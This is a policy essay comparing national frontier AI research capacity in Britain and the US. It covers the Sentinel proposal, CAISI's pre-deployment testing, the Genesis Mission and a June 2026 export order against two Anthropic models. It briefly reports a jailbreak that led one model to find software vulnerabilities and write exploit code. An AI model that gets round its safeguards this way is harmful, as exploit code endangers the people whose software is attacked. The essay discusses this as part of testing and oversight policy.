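# Should a government build its own frontier AI research capacity, or rely on the US or the EU?

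## The 2023 proposal for a British public AI laboratory

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest ones. Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, grew partly out of a London laboratory, and London remains one of its main sites.

A government that wants to know what frontier AI models can do, or to have a say in how companies build and release them, needs technical staff, computing power and access to the models. It can build this research capacity itself or rely on a larger ally to do the work and share the results. For Britain, the obvious allies are the US and the EU.

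In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, the former Labour prime minister's think tank, published a detailed case for Britain to build its own frontier AI research capacity. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) called for a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to test, understand and control advanced AI. William Hague is a former Conservative leader, so the proposal had a sponsor from each of the two main parties. Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues drafted the report.

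James Phillips, one of the drafters, had worked in the prime minister's office. A few months later, he recalled in *Mind games* (Phillips, 2023) that researchers at technology companies had told his team they were much closer to superintelligent AI than anyone was discussing in public, and that some of them were frightened. The government was learning about the frontier from what company staff chose to tell it. Blair and Hague complained that the official channels had missed large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines.

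### What Sentinel was for

Blair and Hague gave the laboratory three objectives, which included developing methods to interrogate and interpret advanced AI systems for safety and helping to design regulation alongside that research. The work would include deciding which tests to run on new models and which to keep secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. People in the field now call part of this work pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it.

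Sentinel would also keep Britain and its partners close to the frontier of AI and advise them. For instance, it might judge whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years and help coordinate a slowdown. Its last objective was to broaden the range of AI designs being developed. Companies were investing heavily in large language models because those sold, and Blair and Hague wanted the state to fund other designs that people could more easily interpret and control.

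The 2023 proposal said that Sentinel should assess and understand the frontier but not advance it, at least "absent safety improvements". The hope was that it would grow into the "brain" of an international regulator, a little like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with other countries free to join. The proposal said Britain should start at once, without waiting for other countries.

They also set four conditions and expected the laboratory to fail if the government broke any of them:

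- It needs enough money to matter globally. They thought no laboratory better than an underfunded one.
- It needs freedom from ordinary civil service rules, on the model of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder with unusual legal freedoms, and it must be able to recruit top technical people.
- A technical expert should lead it, such as the head of a frontier lab, meaning an organisation that trains frontier models.
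- It needs strong information security, to keep dangerous models from leaking and to contain them.

### The DeepMind yardstick

As a reference point for funding, Blair and Hague cited DeepMind's budget of roughly £1 billion a year before its 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's Californian AI laboratory. The filed accounts support this figure. DeepMind reported costs of £780 million in 2020, and its *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements* (2023) gives £1,254 million for 2021 and £1,010 million for 2022. After the merger, the British company's costs stayed in the same range, at £1,391 million in 2023 and £1,114 million in 2024, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

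These figures only approximate the costs of a free-standing laboratory. Other companies in the Google group were DeepMind's only customers and also employed its staff, so the totals depend partly on what the group chose to charge. The fall in 2024, for example, came from lower internal charges. Still, £1 billion was the right order of magnitude for 2023.

That figure is far too low for 2026. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's spending on research and development rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, and that $10.59 billion of the 2025 sum went to Microsoft, one of its computing suppliers. The 2025 sum is roughly fifteen times the DeepMind yardstick, but only part of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent that year, a total that Tanna (2026) gives from audited figures. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing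 shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and the company's own use of its models.

Most of this money buys compute, the processing power that developers use to train, test and run models. Compute is often measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so a chip that runs all year provides 8,760. In 2023 an official review proposed 3,000 AI chips for British researchers, or about 26 million GPU-hours a year. Blair and Hague said this was a tenth of the number of chips OpenAI had used to train a single model, and asked for 30,000.

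Staff have also become more expensive. DeepMind spent £467 million on about 1,000 employees in 2020, or a little under half a million pounds each, according to TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google's business* (2021). OpenAI's British arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). At that rate, £1 billion would pay for about 430 people for a year and leave nothing for computers. The comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because much of OpenAI's figure consists of share awards. A public laboratory also may not need to match private pay to hire people who care about its mission, though it would be recruiting in the same city as these companies.

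### The argument in five premises

Blair and Hague did not lay out their case as a formal argument. Put in order, it rests on five claims:

1. A state needs its own technical body to have a say in how frontier AI develops.
2. The US government will hesitate to do public research of this kind.
3. The EU lacks the technical community to lead it.
4. Britain has the people, largely because of DeepMind.
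5. A public body with enough expertise can deal with the frontier labs as an equal.

The proposal argues that Britain needs a technical body because a government cannot regulate what it can neither understand nor predict. It also says there is a strong chance that Britain would become irrelevant without Sentinel. Cases in which a company or a foreign government changed course because of a public body's findings would support this claim. The claim would look weaker if states with little expertise got their way by other means, such as control of a large market, or if companies listened to an expert body and then carried on as before.

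Blair and Hague argued that the US would hesitate because it is now averse to investing directly in the state's own capabilities. The US government spent $1.73 billion on non-defence AI research in 2022, much of it through contractors and universities, compared with $42 billion in today's money for NASA in one year of the space race. This is weak evidence for a forecast, because the 2022 figure leaves out defence and a small budget that year does not show what an administration would do once the models became alarming. Better evidence would be how many specialists US agencies have hired since 2023, how much compute they have, and which models they can examine. The reasoning also has a gap. Even if the US did enough research, Britain could rely on it only if the US shared the results and kept the models available to allies, so evidence on sharing matters as much as evidence on research.

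Blair and Hague had little evidence about the EU. They noted that it had considered a laboratory like Sentinel but had apparently made no progress, and they suggested that a shallower pool of talent might be one reason. Slow progress can have other causes, such as funding and procedure. Testing the claim would require finding out where European researchers work, whether public bodies in the EU can hire them, and whether any laboratory there trains models near the frontier.

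Events could most easily undermine the claim about Britain's AI talent, because it depends so much on one company. DeepMind accounted for the vast majority of the top AI papers that UK-based researchers published in 2020, according to an analysis that Times Higher Education cited. This is evidence of talent in London, but that talent worked for Google, and Blair and Hague themselves called the country "overly dependent" on this one American-owned firm.

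In August 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the Gemini models (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Kavukcuoglu had already moved to California, as had Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads a key effort on AI coding, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*. Hassabis is staying in London, Google has a new office there and still calls the city an important hub, and at least one DeepMind veteran is leaving for another London company. Britain has therefore not lost its researchers, but the leadership of the main frontier project has moved, along with some of the people best placed to run a Sentinel. Further departures abroad would count against the premise, while a public laboratory that hired former DeepMind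 staff would be strong evidence for it.

Blair and Hague also thought a strong public body could deal with the labs as an equal, speaking "on the same terms as OpenAI and DeepMind", but they did not rely on expertise alone. They wrote that companies might pledge to hand over their code, or be required to by law. Governments might offer public data for training in return, or refuse to buy any model above a certain capability until Sentinel had tested it. These measures depend on legal power and money, which a technical body does not gain through expertise. The best evidence of whether the body could deal with companies as an equal is how much access they give before a release, whether they ever delay or alter a model because of what the testers found, and whether the access continues after a dispute. The body is not an equal if a company or its home government can end that access at will.

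### Could a public laboratory do first-rate work?

All five claims could be true and Sentinel could still fail if public laboratories are bad at this kind of research. Britain already had one candidate for a public AI laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute. It was the national institute for data science and AI, and more than a dozen universities backed it. Blair and Hague judged that it had not kept the country at the cutting edge, and wanted to wind down its AI work and give the money to Sentinel.

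The Turing's director, Sir Adrian Smith, rejected this. In a reply published by Times Higher Education, he called the comments about the Turing "ill-informed" and said that the Tony Blair Institute had not sought a wide range of opinions. He argued that the government needed a trusted adviser on AI and that the Turing was uniquely placed to be one, with experts across the country and partners in industry and the public sector. He also said it should receive significant new investment. Smith was defending the Turing and did not object to the idea of public capacity. He cited its applied projects and its ability to bring people together, but neither is evidence against the charge that it had fallen behind on the most advanced models.

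Later events at the Turing gave some support to its critics. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* reports that an independent panel found some of the institute's research internationally leading, but its governance one of the barriers to its national role. In August 2025 the institute agreed to a government demand for more work on defence and national security. Employees had alleged that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, threatened to withdraw its funding if it refused, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Sentinel would face the same risk, because legal freedom like ARIA's protects a laboratory from procurement forms, but much less from a minister who controls the budget and wants different work.

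Blair and Hague cited Mila, the Montreal institute led by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, as proof that public money can buy excellent research. Mila came 22nd, on a relatively small budget, in a ranking of the world's most highly cited AI papers that one of the report's authors had worked on with the analytics company Zeta Alpha. Blair and Hague admitted that such measures have significant limitations. A small team with modest computers can publish very good ideas and be widely cited for them, so the ranking is weak evidence that Mila could train a model to rival OpenAI's, which takes large-scale engineering and far more money.

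### Four levels of capacity

The problem with the Mila example recurs throughout the debate, because "frontier AI research capacity" can mean at least four things, with very different costs.

| Level | The work | What it mainly takes | Place in the 2023 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing other people's models | Finding out what a company's model can do, ideally before release | Skilled testers and access to the model | Core of Sentinel |
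| Safety research | Inventing ways to interpret, control and contain models | Research scientists, compute, and often the model's internal parameters | Core of Sentinel |
| Training below the frontier | Building a useful model that the leaders have already passed | An engineering team and a moderate amount of compute | A separate proposal for an open-access language model |
| Training frontier models | Matching or beating the best companies | Billions of pounds a year and a very large staff | Outside Sentinel's stated purpose |

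Safety researchers can do some of their work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but they need the developer's cooperation to work on the strongest closed models.

Blair and Hague recommended public funding for a multilingual model that researchers could use for less than £40 an hour. They put the cost of training a comparable open model at £1.5 million, far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars they estimated for OpenAI's training runs, and they expected billion-dollar runs soon.

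Sentinel does not fit neatly into one level. Its stated purpose is to understand the frontier, which suggests testing and safety research. But to invent new kinds of algorithm and show that they could rival commercial ones, it would have to train models of some size. The budget yardstick makes its level even less clear, because it comes from a company whose business was building advanced AI. A body that only tests models could do a great deal with much less than £1 billion a year, but that sum would be far too small for training frontier models.

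Other contributions to the British debate also conflate the levels. *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, a policy brief from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, defines AI sovereignty as a nation's capacity to "develop, control, and govern" AI according to its own priorities, though a country might govern AI fairly well while developing very little of it.

Each of the five premises can hold for testing models and fail for training them, or the reverse. The US government might build a serious testing centre but leave all frontier training to companies, in which case Blair and Hague were wrong about testing and right about training. The EU might have plenty of people to test models but too few to build one. Britain seems to have ample researchers for a testing body of a few hundred people, but a frontier developer can be much larger. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September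 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

It is harder to say which kind of public body could deal with the labs as an equal. A body that only tests models depends on companies for access, which puts it in a weak position. Training its own frontier models would make it less dependent and give it the experience to know what to ask, but companies might show it less because it would also be their competitor.

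## AI research inside the US government

Blair and Hague predicted that the US government would hesitate to do public research on frontier AI. Two federal programmes now provide evidence on whether they were right. A small centre in the Commerce Department examines companies' frontier models, and the Department of Energy runs a much larger effort to apply AI to science.

### What CAISI does

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, five months after the British proposal. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Under Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it has done most of its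 work under the name CAISI.

CAISI is the AI industry's main contact in the federal government for testing. It evaluates American and foreign models and looks for abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. It also researches how to measure AI systems and drafts standards for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden years. Under these agreements, a developer gives CAISI a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. With safeguards on, a model refuses dangerous requests, so testers learn more about how well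 it refuses than about what it could do. CAISI can also test in classified settings with specialists from other agencies. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

This is the pre-deployment testing that Blair and Hague wanted from Sentinel, and the US government began it without much hesitation. The number of evaluations is a poor guide to their depth, though. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI but none from CAISI. CAISI may have given the companies findings that they did not publish. No law requires the companies or other parts of the government to act on CAISI's findings.

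CAISI is also very small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. It also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so Transformer puts CAISI's funds for the year at about $15 million. Anthropic spent about $10 million on computing every five hours in the first half of 2026. AISI has six to eight times as much money as CAISI, depending on whether one counts the loan.

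### CAISI's loss of standing in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over as director, and the White House forced him out four days later. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Most people who know how frontier models work learned it at a handful of companies, so a government that holds candidates' last employer against them will have fewer qualified people to recruit.

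Chris Fall replaced Burns and announced the three new testing agreements in early May. Later that month, White House officials had CAISI remove the announcement from the Commerce Department's website while they finished an executive order on AI and security.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence. The Commerce Department has only a consulting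 role, through the head of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

About a week later Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The centre kept testing models and advising other agencies in private. The Hindustan Times story describes a split inside the administration, with some officials thinking the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the release of models.

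OpenAI argued for keeping and strengthening CAISI, possibly because it respects CAISI's testers, whom OpenAI's policy chief called capable of sophisticated work. It may also prefer being tested by a civilian body, which has no power to delay a release, to being tested by security officials, who might find a way to delay one.

In the same month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI, which is part of that department, seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer reports that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which came from a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials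 afterwards, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. CAISI also played little part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Part of this account comes from unnamed sources, and test results can influence a decision even when the people who produced them don't take part in the discussions. Still, the decision concerned a specific model that the government's own specialists had just examined. If their work had little influence on that decision, it is hard to think of one it would influence much.

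Fall resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped.

The White House meanwhile launched two initiatives alongside the centre. On 29 September the leaders of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for outside reviews and risk assessments of their models. Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the announcement did not specify what authority the group would have, and nothing published gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

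The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the Force's reported charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about hacking incidents and security breaches. Companies now choose whether to share this information. The Force is a committee of senior officials and does not do technical research.

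Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and CAISI is badly placed to resist pressure because it has an acting director and no public reports.

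### Money and recruitment

Members of both parties in Congress want to strengthen CAISI. In June the science committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

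The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. House rules were also an obstacle, because they stop a committee from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which Transformer gives as $20 million. In July, at the hearing covered in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Obernolte again said the centre would need close to $100 million a year.

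A law would make CAISI harder to abolish and perhaps more attractive to work for. The bill would not make companies follow CAISI's advice. A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would put CAISI in charge of licensing private auditors and require frontier companies to have one, but a company could still ignore its auditor's recommendations.

Officials say recruitment is a large part of the problem. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, told the July hearing that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could bring in talented people for "tours of duty", a few years of public service in the middle of a private career, and said this required money. The House bill also limits recruitment by capping the number of specialists CAISI may hire as "critical technical experts". Obernolte proposed an amendment to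 remove the cap but withdrew that one as well.

Other parts of the government have also had trouble hiring technologists. The administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring them into federal agencies. Six months later it had hired ten people, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), even though it had been recruiting specifically for cyber talent.

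CAISI has recruited better than these difficulties would suggest. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, and according to Transformer, its staff are widely regarded as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Burns was willing to leave private research to run it. So a public body can attract a few excellent people on government pay, though nobody has shown that it could attract hundreds. The way the White House treated Burns is likely to put off the next candidate.

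### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy leads the mission through its 17 national laboratories. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

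The order requires the department to build a shared platform that gives researchers computing power, scientific data, AI agents and automated laboratories. It also calls for "domain-specific foundation models", large models trained on data from one scientific field and then adapted to many tasks within it. It does not call for a general-purpose model to compete with those of the leading companies.

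The work starts with computers and data, the laboratories' main strengths. The laboratories operate some of the world's largest supercomputers. Slides in the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) list three newer AI machines, one built in partnership with AMD and two with Nvidia and Oracle. The laboratories also hold decades of experimental results, and their staff have been cleaning up hundreds of datasets so AI systems can use them.

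Energy Department scientists use companies' models for general-purpose AI. The Genesis Mission platform's Model Access Gateway lets a researcher pick a commercial model and start using it without waiting for procurement. The department demonstrated the gateway in a recorded video in July, after several delays, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The gateway could save scientists a good deal of time, but it gives them the same commercial models that other customers use.

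Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory connected AlphaEvolve, an AI system that generates and improves computer code, to the Frontier supercomputer to make scientific programs run faster. MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* reports that some work that might have taken months or years took days. The gains depended on the laboratory's skill in defining what counted as an improvement and checking the results, but Google supplied the AI system.

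The department also wants models that its scientists can inspect and modify. In May it chose Reflection AI, an American start-up, to supply open-weight models to the national laboratories in return for access to government compute, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, said that scientists cannot make discoveries with a closed model because they cannot take it apart. The Oak Ridge result suggests that this claim is too strong, and Laskin has a commercial interest in making it. When the partnership began, Reflection had not yet publicly released a frontier open-weight model.

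The laboratories build some models themselves. A consortium called ModCon draws on all the laboratories, and the department's slides show projects under way on foundation models for fusion and for imaging with light and neutrons. ModCon also has teams for safety and security, model evaluation and AI self-improvement, which frontier companies also study. Its first published package, described in ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026), was a set of guidance and workflows that help scientists use AI coding tools. The package is useful but modest compared with the aims of the executive order.

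Most of the project money goes to teams that apply AI to a scientific problem. In July the Department of Energy announced 278 awards worth $250 million, including $60 million for one project on nuclear energy. Companies took part in more of these awards than universities or national laboratories did. In October the department added 12 larger projects worth $159 million (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One project will build a simulated copy of an experimental fusion device, and another, led by MIT, will use AI to speed up calculations in particle physics.

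Companies have pledged several times as much as these awards are worth. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, reports that 11 of them have promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia accounts for $1 billion, AMD for $500 million and OpenAI for $200 million, and Anthropic and Google are also contributing. Credits for a company's own products cost it less than their face value and bring in users, so the total overstates what the companies are giving up. The pledges still show how much the programme depends on private suppliers.

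The government is still spending heavily. Around 15 federal agencies have together committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, said a lack of money was holding it back. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion in 2027 for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, roughly a fortieth of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting money from other research.

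### Genesis-Science-1

Genesis-Science-1 is the closest the US government has publicly come to building a general AI model. The Department of Energy and Arcee AI, a small American developer of open-weight models, announced it in July 2026. They want it to carry out scientific computing tasks from plan to report and keep a record that another researcher can check.

Arcee AI (2026) set out who does what:

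| Stage | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Securing the compute | Arcee |
| Supplying scientific data, simulation records and research software | National laboratories and outside contributors |
| Reviewing the department's material before release to the project | Department of Energy |
| Curating the training data | Arcee |
| Training the model | Arcee |
| Turning research materials into practice tasks for the model | Arcee |
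| Choosing representative tasks and designing evaluations | National laboratories |
| Checking that the model's results are scientifically sound | National laboratories |
| Releasing the model | Arcee |

The national laboratories have a great deal of expert judgement to contribute, which companies find hard to obtain. A practice task might give a model an old program, a half-finished simulation and contradictory logs, and ask it to work out what to do next. Only people who do such work can judge whether the model did it well.

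But Arcee finds the chips, runs the training and fixes what goes wrong, which is the engineering that distinguishes a model developer from a model user. When the project ends, the laboratories will know more about how to judge a model, but the company will have most of the experience of training one. The government could have done more of this work itself, since it owns large computers and employs thousands of scientists who know how to use them.

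Genesis-Science-1 is the first of a planned series, and later models could give the laboratories a larger part in training. The Department of Energy (2026) has invited other organisations to contribute models and data. The programme's portal gave 14 August as the first deadline for applications and listed Arcee as the only existing partner (Department of Energy, 2026).

### Is any of this frontier research by the state?

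Government employees at CAISI do frontier research when they test what unreleased frontier models can do. They do not train the models, and they can examine one only if its developer agrees.

Genesis is mostly research on AI for science, not on general-purpose AI. A better model of a fusion plasma could be at the frontier of physics without helping the government understand how Anthropic's or OpenAI's next model will behave. The exceptions are ModCon's teams on safety and self-improvement, which could grow into serious research on general-purpose AI, but so far they have published too little to judge them by.

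The military buys its models too. In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). An intelligence agency may be training a large model in secret, but a frontier programme would need billions of dollars' worth of chips and many scarce engineers, and would be hard to hide from the companies that supply both.

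### Americans who want the government to build models

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work). This was the first recommendation in its annual report. Despite the comparison, the commission mainly proposed to pay private companies to go faster, through long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the project to get priority for scarce supplies.

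In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued that the government should build its own AI models. They saw a risk in depending on a few powerful and lightly regulated companies, which are hard to replace, can charge a great deal, and may have commercial interests that differ from the country's. A government with its own AI capability would have an alternative, and staff who understood the technology well enough to oversee private suppliers. Sitaraman and Pascal also wanted stricter regulation of the companies, somewhat like the rules for utilities.

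Obernolte also worries that advanced AI research will happen only in private, at companies that can afford the computing power, and not at universities. His committee voted 29 to 0 to make the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives academics access to computing and data, permanent in law. This would support independent research without requiring the government to train a frontier model.

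*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, is the best-known reply to the Manhattan Project idea. It argues that China would not passively accept a US attempt to gain a decisive lead. China would see the enormous data centres and might respond with sabotage, which could escalate into a wider conflict. This is a serious objection to a declared race for superintelligence, but it applies much less to a modest public laboratory of the kind that Sitaraman and Pascal had in mind.

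Cost is a bigger obstacle. Congress refused to give the Energy Department's AI and quantum office $1.2 billion, and a public frontier laboratory would need several times that every year. It would also have to hire from companies that already outbid CAISI for staff. A cheaper laboratory could train smaller models and teach its staff a lot, but the government would still need private companies for the strongest systems.

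Open-weight models offer some of the same independence as training a model, for less money. Arcee points out that a laboratory with its own copy of a model can keep one version for years, adapt it and run it on its own machines without ongoing access to a company's service. This addresses much of the worry about being locked in to a supplier. However, the government does not gain the expertise that comes from training models, and it still depends on some company continuing to release good ones.

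CAISI's recent history also shows a political obstacle to Sitaraman and Pascal's hope that public ownership would make AI serve the public. A White House that can remove CAISI's director after four days and stop the centre from publishing its work could also decide what a government-built model is for. A public laboratory would need legal protection from such interference, which even CAISI, at a tiny fraction of the size, does not yet have.

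### How far the 2023 prediction has held

Blair and Hague were right about training. More than three years later, the US government has no public programme to train frontier models, and even its flagship open model comes from a company. They were wrong about testing at first, since the government had a testing body before the end of 2023 and got access to unreleased models from most of the leading developers. Its commitment has since weakened, and its testing budget has stayed flat while the models have improved greatly.

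Their explanation is less convincing. They thought the US had become averse to investing directly in the state's own capabilities, but Genesis is a large investment of that kind, in supercomputers, data and scientific staff. The government seems to hold back specifically where American companies already do the work. That choice is understandable, because the government can buy the companies' models, call in their executives and restrict whom they serve, as it did in June. Britain has far less power over those companies, so the American decision to leave training to them is weak evidence about whether Britain needs research capacity of its own.

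Whether the US shares what it learns matters more to an ally. Any government could read CAISI's public assessments, but the 2 June order put classified benchmarks in their place at the centre of the process. The order provides for sharing results with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" and does not mention allies. CAISI and AISI have an agreement to share research and testing, and there is no public evidence that this has stopped. But Britain would be relying on a private channel to a centre that has no permanent director and whose findings appear to have little influence in Washington.

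## The June 2026 US order that cut off Claude Fable 5

An ally that relies on the US for frontier AI needs access to the models as well as American test results. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using two of Anthropic's models, and in response the company shut both models down worldwide.

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its classifiers, which are separate AI systems, pass requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 came without the safeguards on hacking. It was available only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software.

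Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside and outside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

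| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general release | Open to Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off worldwide | Off worldwide |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Still limited to approved US organisations |

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. He cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep goods away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown examined both grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

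Both were new uses of the law. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its trained parameters or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence applies to specific countries, but the order covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

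Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). If he is right, the department can cut off every ally on its own within hours.

### The disputed flaw

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In his letter, Lutnick raised the fear that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use the models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

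Anthropic replied that the technique mostly amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company said that all eight of the other models it tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a flagship product at stake, but it had some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter calling the models only an incremental advance on their rivals. Anthropic also says that CAISI, which had little part in the decision, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

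The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. Export law may therefore have been a convenient way to make an American company withdraw a product, and foreign users may have lost access only as a side effect, though this is an inference. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a rival explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group would gain access to Mythos through the jailbreak, but this rests on anonymous sources.

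### The terms of restoration

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. On the same day, at the government's request, another American developer limited its newest models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

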